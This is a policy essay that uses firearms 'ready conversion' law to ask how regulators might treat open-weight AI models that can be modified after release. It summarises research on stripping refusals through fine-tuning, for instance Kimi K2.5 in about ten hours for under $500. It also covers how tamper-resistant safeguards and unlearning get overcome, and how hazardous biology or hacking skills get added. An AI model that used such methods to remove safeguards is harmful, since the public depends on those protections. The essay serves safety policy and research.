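Only the general test covers the sporting rifle, but it is broad enough to cover the AR-15 too. A legislature could accept that and put the duties on sellers alone, as California did for pistols. Oldham's phrase about felons would then lose most of its force, but the law would still restrict sales of a very popular rifle because a small number of buyers might convert it.

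A rule on conversion parts burdens almost no one who has a lawful purpose, because it covers a single part only if the part's sole use is conversion. For the same reason, it misses ordinary parts that can also convert a gun and conversions that need no added part. Its effectiveness also depends on the part being hard to make, and ATF's account of how 3D printing changed home gun-making suggests that such parts are getting easier to make.

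California's law gives the maker something specific to fix, which it can do for every future pistol. But the law won't cover the next method of conversion until the legislature amends the definition. A general test wouldn't need amending, though courts might take years to decide whether the new method was easy enough to meet the test.

### The model, the add-on or the kind of change

A legislature worried about latent AI capability would have the same choice of targets. It could regulate the general model, the data or add-on that modifies it, or only models susceptible to a specified kind of modification.

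Oldham's objection is serious for a rule on general models. If modest fine-tuning can change the behaviour of most open-weight models, a broad readiness test might cover nearly all of them, and everyone with a copy would possess a regulated item. The legislature could narrow the test by counting only skills that a developer had suppressed, as in the flaw-finding model, but the test would then miss a model that lacked a skill and could easily be taught it.

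The closest AI equivalent to an auto sear is probably an adapter, a small file of changes to a model's weights that people can share separately and load onto the model. Like a converter made for one family of pistols, an adapter generally works only with the model it was made for. A legislature could ban adapters whose sole purpose is to remove safeguards or add a hazardous skill, without restricting the models themselves. This would burden the people who make the change rather than everyone who uses the model.

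Data is harder to regulate in this way. Someone could use a collection of dangerous requests with full answers to remove a model's refusals, but safety researchers might use the same collection to test whether refusals hold. A rule limited to items meant "solely and exclusively" for conversion would not cover it, and a looser rule would put the researchers at legal risk. Training software is even less suitable because people use it for every kind of fine-tuning, so it is more like a drill than a sear. Scarcity also offers less protection. Dodson's stock of sears was finite, but people can copy an adapter without limit, and a skilled user may not need someone else's.

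A rule based on a named kind of change would require the developer to show that a specified procedure, such as fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, does not bring out the hazardous skill. Developers would know before release what to test, and one that failed could change the model and try again. California's clause on the polymer notch suggests making the result decisive, so that a developer gets no credit for a safeguard that the procedure defeats. But a model that passes might still show the skill after a slightly different procedure. The list of procedures would therefore need frequent revision, probably by an agency, since a legislature would be too slow.

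A rule based on named changes seems the best of these options for regulating the original developer, because only the developer can redesign the model before anyone else has a copy. Adding a ban on single-purpose adapters would cover people who alter models afterwards. Only a general readiness test would cover a hazardous skill that ordinary fine-tuning brings out, if nobody had thought to list that kind of fine-tuning.

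## How much work it takes to change an AI model

A rule aimed at the model, at an add-on or at a named kind of change requires some idea of how much work the change takes. In the gun cases, judges usually had one expert's estimate or one timed conversion. Researchers have now measured the work for several dozen AI models, mostly since 2025. They weren't applying firearms law, but we can use ATF's eight factors for "readily" as a guide to what to look for in their results. The main questions are how much time, skill, equipment, data and money the change took, and whether the model still worked properly afterwards.

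The answers depend heavily on whether someone is restoring a skill, by removing a model's refusals, or adding one that the model never learned.

### Removing refusals

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Removing the model's refusals was the easy part. After further training, it refused almost none of the unsafe requests and still did well on general tests.

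Removing an AI model's refusals can take little time and money. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports on an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model whose hazardous skills were similar to those of leading American models of the time. An expert spent about ten hours and less than $500 on computing to reduce the share of harmful test requests that the model refused from 100% to 5%. The model appeared to keep nearly all of its capabilities. A richer attacker could hardly have done much better, because few refusals were left to remove.

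Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how general this weakness is by trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights). An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Three tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores between 0.86 and 0.93.

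These results are worst cases, because the researchers ran 40 trials for each model and each kind of tampering and reported the most harmful result. A single attempt would usually produce a less harmful one. The judge also gave higher scores to convincing answers, which can still be wrong. To guard against this, Hossain and colleagues counted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. When they dropped that condition, one model's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that would answer harmful questions but had little general knowledge. ATF's feasibility factor covers the same problem in guns, where a conversion can damage the gun or make it malfunction.

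Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A business that adapts a model for an ordinary purpose may therefore accidentally undo part of the model's safeguards. The gun cases offer no real parallel, since fitting a better sight to a rifle doesn't make it automatic.

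All these figures describe the first conversion of a model. Later users can download the altered model, which takes hardly any time, skill or data, whereas a gunsmith must repeat the work for each rifle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A pilot test in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails on models altered in this way.

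### Safeguards built to survive tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Others use "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose a particular body of knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, the developers of these methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers have overcome the best methods within several hundred training steps. A step is one adjustment to the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples. The difference in units may explain part of the gap, because 300 steps with 16 examples each would amount to 4,800 examples.

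The *TamperBench* results nonetheless favour the outside testers. Hossain and colleagues included five published versions of Llama 3 with built-in defences, and attacks overcame the defences in all five. The most successful defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it had cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. The researchers then themselves applied seven defences to each of three models, and none both resisted every attack and left the model useful.

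The defences did better against a weaker attack. In one experiment, the researchers adjusted a defence's settings to suit the model and limited the attacker to 64 steps. The defence reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every defended model in that experiment scored at least 0.82. A safeguard can therefore stop a weak attack but be nearly useless against a stronger one, so whether a model passes a readiness test could depend on how hard the tester tries.

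The difference in effort can be small in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think it's still unclear whether anyone can build enough resistance into a model to seriously hinder misuse.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can instead keep the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text without most of the documents on hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The models trained on filtered text seemed no worse at unrelated subjects. The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions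 about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, using about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of specialist text over 10,000 steps. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long, by the researchers' estimate, as models with safeguards added after initial training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing material.

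This is the best evidence so far that resistance can last, but it comes from the people who built the defence, and Casper and colleagues had found such reports optimistic in general. (Several people worked on both papers.) The computing for the attack would have cost only about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the 550 billion tokens the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much and that anyone who can run 100 steps could easily run more. They describe their results as a lower limit on what a different attack could achieve.

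Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation.

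They also retrained the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The model with the finer filter needed 13 times as much text as one that had learned medicine and then unlearned it, so the filter delayed the recovery of the skill but did not prevent it. The model trained without medical documents needed only about 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned one, far less than the tenfold advantage *Deep Ignorance* reported for a similar filter. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so both results could be correct, but the tenfold advantage may not hold generally.

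Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to restore the missing subject. This is another reason for caution. If the pattern continued in much larger models, that fraction would keep shrinking, although the absolute amount of retraining might still grow.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in the training data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because half of a very large collection is still a lot to learn from. A regulator should therefore ask how much material was left, and not only whether the developer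 filtered the data.

Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. In their review of the research, Casper and colleagues conclude that it can work for whole fields of science or engineering but does little about general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They are unsure whether it works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It is therefore also unclear whether filtering would work for the flaw-finding model in the earlier example.

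A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding a second kind of safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They add that where such information is easy to find, a person could often look it up directly, so the model would contribute little.

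### Adding a skill

Evidence on whether fine-tuning adds much dangerous skill is more mixed than the evidence on refusals. Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's training methods, specialist data and, for biology, practice with a web browser. They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level. For biology, "High" means a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

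The biology scores rose substantially, with most of the improvement coming from removing refusals and from using the browser. On one set of long-form questions, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The altered model was one point better than o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. The altered model fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

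The additional training made almost no difference to the model's hacking ability. The researchers trained it on 264 challenges from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Without hints, it solved none of the longer exercises, which imitate a real network. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in using tools. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early.

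OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but Wallace and colleagues were open about the limits of their attempt. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools and did not put back the text that the company had filtered out. An attacker with more specialists could improve on all of these.

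*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement in hacking from much less work. With eight hours on a single data-centre chip, or the equivalent, the researchers raised a 32-billion-parameter coding model's score by more than 40% on challenges from a contest for high-school students. This figure is relative, so a model that went from solving 50 tasks in 100 to solving 70 would have improved by 40%. The researchers used no outside information or stronger model and deliberately kept the budget small, so the result doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve.

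Differences in method explain part of the apparent conflict between the two results. Wei and colleagues used an older model and easier tasks, which left more room for improvement. They also counted gains from better prompts and repeated attempts as well as from training. Wallace and colleagues already allowed twelve attempts at each professional challenge before they measured any gain. They estimated that the model would solve three-quarters of the challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program can make that many attempts, but on a live system, as Wei and colleagues explain, repeated failures may lock an account or alert the defenders.

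*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) points to larger gains. It found that fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and a stronger closed one in a hazardous area of chemistry. The open-weight model had already lost its refusals, so fine-tuning added a skill rather than restoring one. The three studies suggest that fine-tuning adds more when a model has had less training in the subject. A regulator could not infer from the gpt-oss result that other models are equally hard to improve.

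### Labour and data

The table sets the measurements against the factors that courts have used for guns.

| Factor | Removing refusals | Adding a skill or missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 hours for Kimi K2.5 | 17 hours was not enough for the *Deep Ignorance* models |
| Skill | One expert for Kimi K2.5 | Machine-learning skill, plus specialists to prepare the data |
| Equipment | Data-centre chips | From two chips to a large company's training system |
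| Data | 64 examples for a 70-billion-parameter model | About 300 million tokens of specialist text was not enough for the *Deep Ignorance* models |
| Cost | Under $500 in computing for Kimi K2.5 | From 8 hours of one chip's time to a budget above $1 million |
| Result | Few refusals left and little loss of ability | From almost no gain to about 40% of the gap to a stronger model |

The $500 figure for Kimi K2.5 covers only computing. If the expert charged $100 an hour, ten hours of work would cost $1,000, at least twice as much as the computing. The $500 figure also leaves out the years the expert spent learning the trade, just as timings by ATF's specialists left out their years of training.

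Nobody seems to have run a proper trial with beginners. The closest evidence is an informal account, *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model*, whose author had worked on AI safety for little more than a month and got Kimi K2.5 to answer harmful test questions in detail. But a newcomer to AI safety may be an experienced programmer, and people who fail at such projects seldom write about them. ATF's 21-minute test of the Polymer80 kit was also a single trial, but the agency set out to measure how long the work took.

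Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing when adding a skill to a model. In their attempt to restore biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of more than 24,000 documents, whose creators had spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and test questions. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker starting from nothing might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute. Wallace and colleagues likewise thought preparing some of their data took more expertise than a novice would have.

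Once someone has built and shared a dataset, though, others can use it without repeating that work. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much of a bottleneck data is.

### Whether the work is getting cheaper

OpenAI's million-dollar budget in 2025 and the $500 spent on Kimi K2.5 in 2026 paid for different kinds of change. OpenAI was trying to add skills, while the expert who worked on Kimi K2.5 was removing refusals, which was probably cheap in 2025 as well. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that costs have collapsed. To measure how fast costs fall, someone would have to repeat the same change on the same model at intervals, and none of these studies did so.

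The evidence is also mixed on whether models will become harder or easier to change. Better filtering of training data should make the next generation harder to change, at least in some scientific subjects. Bigger models need more chips to fine-tune, but if the pattern Rathi and Radford found holds, they need less retraining relative to their size.

The trend is easier to predict for a model that is already public. The work needed to change it will tend to fall, and is unlikely to rise much, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have downloaded, while other people can find easier methods, build datasets and share altered versions.

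### What a test can miss

Researchers have known for some time that people can make a model more capable after its release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving finished models, such as fine-tuning and giving them tools. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Those figures are for 2023 models, and the OpenAI hacking result suggests that developers now make some of these improvements themselves before release.

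A successful modification proves that a model can gain a skill with a given amount of work, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another team might succeed with better data, more attempts or a different method. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the danger from models that were already public, and concluded that it would add little. It reached this conclusion even though it had not fine-tuned the rival models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Under firearms law, by contrast, whether a kit counts as a firearm doesn't depend on whether similar kits are already for sale. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the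 last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

Outside testers may have little time before anyone can alter a model. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In those eleven days, an expert with access to the weights could repeat the ten hours of work on Kimi K2.5, but probably could not build a specialist dataset and find out what skills someone could add.

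## Writing a ready-conversion test for AI

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which contained something close to a readiness test. It defined a class of dangerous AI models by what somebody could turn a model into as well as by what it already did. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and in practice a simple number was used in place of the hardest phrase in the definition.

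### The 2023 definition

The order called these models "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", great skill at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples included making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

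In the terms of firearms law, "exhibits" is a function test and "could be easily modified to exhibit" is a readiness test. The definition doesn't mention guns, so the resemblance may be accidental. "Modified" covers both bringing back a suppressed skill and adding a new one, so it is closer to the Gun Control Act's "converted" than to the National Firearms Act's "restored". The order did not explain "easily", and it gave no example to compare other cases with, as the Gun Control Act does by naming the starter gun.

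The definition did settle one point that judges had to argue about, because it covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous use. A developer therefore could not have used Mark Brown's argument to claim that the version it released, refusals included, was the model's original state.

The order's consequences were mild. It required the Commerce Department to have companies that were developing such models, or intended to, report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Until the department set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

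For most models, therefore, only the amount of computation counted. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that crossing the threshold was both necessary and sufficient. A company could work out its duties without knowing what "easily" meant. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported that no known model had crossed the general threshold at the end of 2024. Nobody therefore learned much about how officials would have applied the readiness test to a real model.

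### What became of the phrase

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order that creates a category, "covered frontier models", for voluntary oversight without licensing. The National Security Agency will use a classified process to decide which models qualify, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. Developers have even less information about how the standard is applied than gun makers who can't read ATF's letters to their competitors, though this matters less while the oversight is voluntary.

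At least one bill still uses the 2023 wording. Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the House in March. It would require the Federal Trade Commission to write rules on what companies must disclose about their models. A company is covered if its model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk. It is also covered if the model has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or if the company used more than 10^26 operations to train it, counting any later fine-tuning the company did itself.

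The bill exempts any "fully open-source model", a term it doesn't define. If the exemption includes models whose weights anyone can download, the readiness test would not cover the models that outsiders can modify most freely. In 2023 the sentence about safeguards was part of a definition that included dangerous performance. The bill instead attaches it to a definition of "foundation model" that lists only general features, such as size and breadth of use, which safeguards would not affect.

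Other drafters have avoided the problem by defining covered models by training computation alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could suggest a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

### The EU's number for modification

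The European Union has a rough numerical threshold for modifications to AI models, but its purpose is to decide who takes on a provider's legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, somebody who modifies another company's model takes on these duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

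The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same extra data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the limit today. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

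A rule like this gives clear notice, but it would miss nearly every change that researchers have measured. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed roughly 600 times as much text as it used to reach a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals also takes far less computation than that third.

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, criticise the limit for this reason, noting that even minimal fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways. They would keep the one-third limit but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what the change might lead to, and would treat the modifier as a provider if either test was met. This would cover someone who used very little computing to fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech, but it would also bring back the kind of judgement that the numerical limit was meant to replace.

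A lower percentage would not help much. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by a significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much computation as the original training. They recommend counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15%. But in three model families they examined, fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original computation markedly affected test scores, particularly for narrow tasks. Hazardous skills are usually narrow, so general performance is the wrong measure for them.

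California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, used a fixed threshold instead. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original model must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, so the computing threshold was just under 30% of the original computation for the smallest covered models and a lower share for larger ones.

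The EU rule and the 2023 order do agree on safeguards. A provider cannot take its model out of the EU's systemic-risk class by pointing to the protections it has added. The Commission regards these protections as ways to manage a risk that still exists.

### One model and three changes

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 1.2×10^25 operations. The model is good at finding flaws in software, but the company has trained it to refuse requests to do so. The company also removed most of the text on one hazardous branch of biology from the training data, so the model knows little about that subject.

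Someone might restore the model's ability to find flaws by removing its refusals. Someone else might try to teach it the missing biology with 300 million tokens of specialist text, as in *Deep Ignorance*. A large organisation might retrain it on the biology and much else, with a third as much computation as the company used. The table applies ATF's eight factors to each change.

| Factor | Restoring flaw-finding | Adding biology by modest fine-tuning | Adding biology by large-scale retraining |
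|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 hours | About 30 hours on 16 chips, plus the time to collect the text | About four months on 1,000 chips |
| Ease | Routine for a specialist | Routine training, but the text is hard to choose and check | Difficult throughout |
| Expertise | One machine-learning expert | The same, plus help from biologists | An experienced training team, plus biologists |
| Equipment | Rented chips | Rented chips | A large computing cluster |
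| Parts availability (data) | Perhaps a few dozen examples | 300 million tokens of specialist text | Several trillion tokens, most of them general |
| Expense | Under $500 for computing | About $1,500 for computing, and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars for data | Over $4 million for computing |
| Scope (share of original computation) | Negligible | 0.0015% | 33% |
| Feasibility | Model keeps nearly all its ability | Doubtful | Probably works, but untested |

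The time and cost figures for restoring the skill come from the expert who removed the refusals of Kimi K2.5, and they rest on the assumption that refusals about software flaws are no harder to remove than the others. The figures for modest fine-tuning are scaled up from the *Deep Ignorance* attack, which used models with 6.9 billion parameters, on the assumption that the work grows in proportion to model size. The figures for large-scale retraining are calculated from an assumed rate of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip and the drafting paper's estimate that 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024.

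Restoring the flaw-finding looks easy on every factor except expertise, and retraining looks hard on almost all of them. Modest fine-tuning is hard to classify because the computing is cheap but the data is expensive and the result is uncertain. The *Deep Ignorance* attack fell short, and the substantial gain in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry study came from a model whose developer is not known to have filtered out the subject. Publishing a good biology dataset would remove the largest expense, but the fine-tuning might still not work.

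### Where the four views would draw the line

A regulator who thinks ready conversion is enough would count the flaw-finding as a capability of the model on the day of release, but would exclude the biology if only large-scale retraining could add it, much as ATF excludes an unformed block of metal. Justice Gorsuch's method would not settle whether to count the biology if modest fine-tuning could add it. The method works for a conversion that is no harder than the reference in any respect, and this fine-tuning requires a biologist and a dataset, which removing refusals does not.

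A regulator who judged a model as it stood at release would not count a skill blocked by refusals or biology skill that someone added later. The law would apply to whoever removed the refusals or added the biology, if the authorities could find them. The EU's rules for modifiers take a similar form, but their one-third limit would exempt both people unless the Commission considered more than that limit.

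The design view would cover the flaw-finding, because the company built that skill and then added refusals, but not the biology, which the company deliberately left out. The biology would remain excluded even if a public dataset later made it easy to add, so a developer would benefit from an honest attempt at filtering whether or not the filtering lasted.

Someone who shared Judge O'Connor's concern about fair notice could accept any of these lines if the rule stated it clearly beforehand. A limit of ten hours and $500 would be clear enough, even if the legislature had chosen those figures badly, but "could be easily modified" would not.

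The disagreement is about the first two changes, because none of the four views gives a good reason to count a skill that takes months of retraining on a thousand chips.

### Choosing a reference conversion

The best candidate for a reference conversion is the removal of refusals from Kimi K2.5. Whoever did this recorded the time and computing cost and measured the model's refusals before and after. It was one attempt on one model, so as evidence it has much the same weaknesses as ATF's 21-minute test of the Polymer80 kit. Before relying on it, an agency should have several people repeat the task and record their training, hours and any data they had to find. The agency could publish those records without the method.

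The agency could then express the whole job as a price. At $100 an hour for the expert's time, the work on Kimi K2.5 costs about $1,500, including computing. Using a price avoids the problem of how to weigh time against skill, which was left unsolved in the starter gun example. The agency can put a market price on both a task that takes a specialist an hour and one that takes a novice a week. The method doesn't work for things nobody sells, such as data held only by a government laboratory, so the rule would have to treat those separately.

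A reference shows which models are clearly covered, but developers also need to know which are clearly exempt. The legislature could add an upper limit, for example $50,000 in total, including labour and data. A model that someone could make dangerous for $1,500 or less would be covered automatically, and one that would cost more than $50,000 to make dangerous would be exempt. The agency would rule in advance on models in between. Under these limits, the hypothetical model would be covered because of its ability to find flaws. Making it dangerous in biology would cost close to $50,000 if the attacker had to build the dataset and well below that if a suitable one were public, assuming the fine-tuning worked at all. Both amounts are illustrative, and nothing in the research shows that they are the right ones.

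Whatever figures the legislature chose, it should not let the agency lower the standard each time the work gets easier. Suppose new software cut the time needed to remove Kimi K2.5's refusals to one hour. If the agency made that the new standard, a model that took five hours to alter would no longer be covered automatically, although it would be easier to misuse than Kimi K2.5 was when the standard was set. The legislature should keep the effort originally recorded as the standard unless it decides that the standard was wrong.

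A draft rule might cover any model that, on the day of release, a skilled engineer could bring to a listed level of dangerous performance for no more than a stated total cost. The rule would take into account any data and software the engineer could realistically obtain. Most of the remaining difficulties come from the term "listed level" and from the assumption that one engineer works on one copy.

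### Capability comes in degrees

A gun that fires automatically is legally a machine gun however badly it works, but there is no such cut-off for a model's skill at finding flaws, since it may find 1 in 100 or 90 in 100.

The rule would have to set a threshold for capability. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones available, so its threshold rises as the technology improves. Hacker and Holweg object that a model could then leave the systemic-risk class just because somebody released a better one. They prefer a fairly stable threshold, which seems right for hazardous skills, because a model that can help a beginner make a weapon remains dangerous after a more capable one appears.

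The rule must also specify how the tester runs the model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to run a model can usually make up for about 100 times less computation in training. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the estimated score depended heavily on the number of attempts allowed. A score therefore means little unless the rule sets how many attempts and how much computation the tester may use. These conditions make the rule longer, but a readiness test can still work once they and the level are fixed.

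### Testing is expensive

An ATF examiner can fire a converted gun in a few seconds. To test the hypothetical model, an evaluator must alter it and then measure a skill, perhaps with specialists to judge the answers. The altered model is hazardous, so the evaluator has to keep it secure. If the law covered every fine-tuned model on the internet, no agency could test them all.

Drafting can deal with most of this too. A computation threshold could pick out the models worth testing, and the law could make developers pay for the tests. The EU already places a similar burden on providers. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must supply the evidence if it thinks the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The law applies without anyone having to test the model first. But a small model with one dangerous skill might never reach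 the threshold, so the agency would also need the power to select particular models below it, as the Commission can.

### A failed attempt proves little

In the museum case, a gunsmith could see that the German G-3 rifle had no barrel and explain why one was hard to get. Nobody can inspect a model's weights in the same way and list the missing skills, so an evaluator who fails to elicit biology skills from a model has not shown that it can't be readily converted.

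A rule that specifies the procedure, like California's for pistols, can still settle who is responsible, because a developer whose model passed would have done its duty. But treating a pass as evidence of safety would be a mistake, and the comparison with an inspected gun fails if it is used to justify doing so.

### One conversion can supply everyone

The biggest problem with comparing AI models to guns is that an altered model can be copied. If a conversion cost $50,000, converting a hundred guns would cost $5 million, but a hundred people could split the cost of altering one model and pay $500 each.

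The danger from an open-weight model thus depends less on the effort an ordinary person would need than on whether any one group has the skill and money to make the change and is willing to share the result. The judge in *Aguilar-Espinosa* wanted to assume a reasonably skilled worker, but for open weights the rule should assume an expert. The $50,000 limit suggested above also looks too low. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. That figure is more cautious for a model that anyone can download, though few groups that spent so much would give the result away. Even a $1 million limit would exclude the large-scale retraining in the example.

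The comparison works better for a model whose weights stay with the company. Customers can alter such a model only through the company's own fine-tuning service, they can't download a copy, and each customer has to repeat the work of converting it. The company can also close the service if someone finds an easy way to convert the model, much as a gun maker can stop selling a kit.

Copying is a bigger problem with open weights because a failed attempt to convert a model is such weak evidence that it can't be converted. If someone finds a cheap way to add the biology a month after release, the agency can reclassify the model, but thousands of people may already have it. Better wording can't solve this, but the legislature could require a delay between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights, and give outside evaluators access to the weights in the meantime. The planned gap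 for Kimi K3 was eleven days. A few months would give several teams time to build datasets and try different methods, and the company could still keep the weights private if one of them succeeded.
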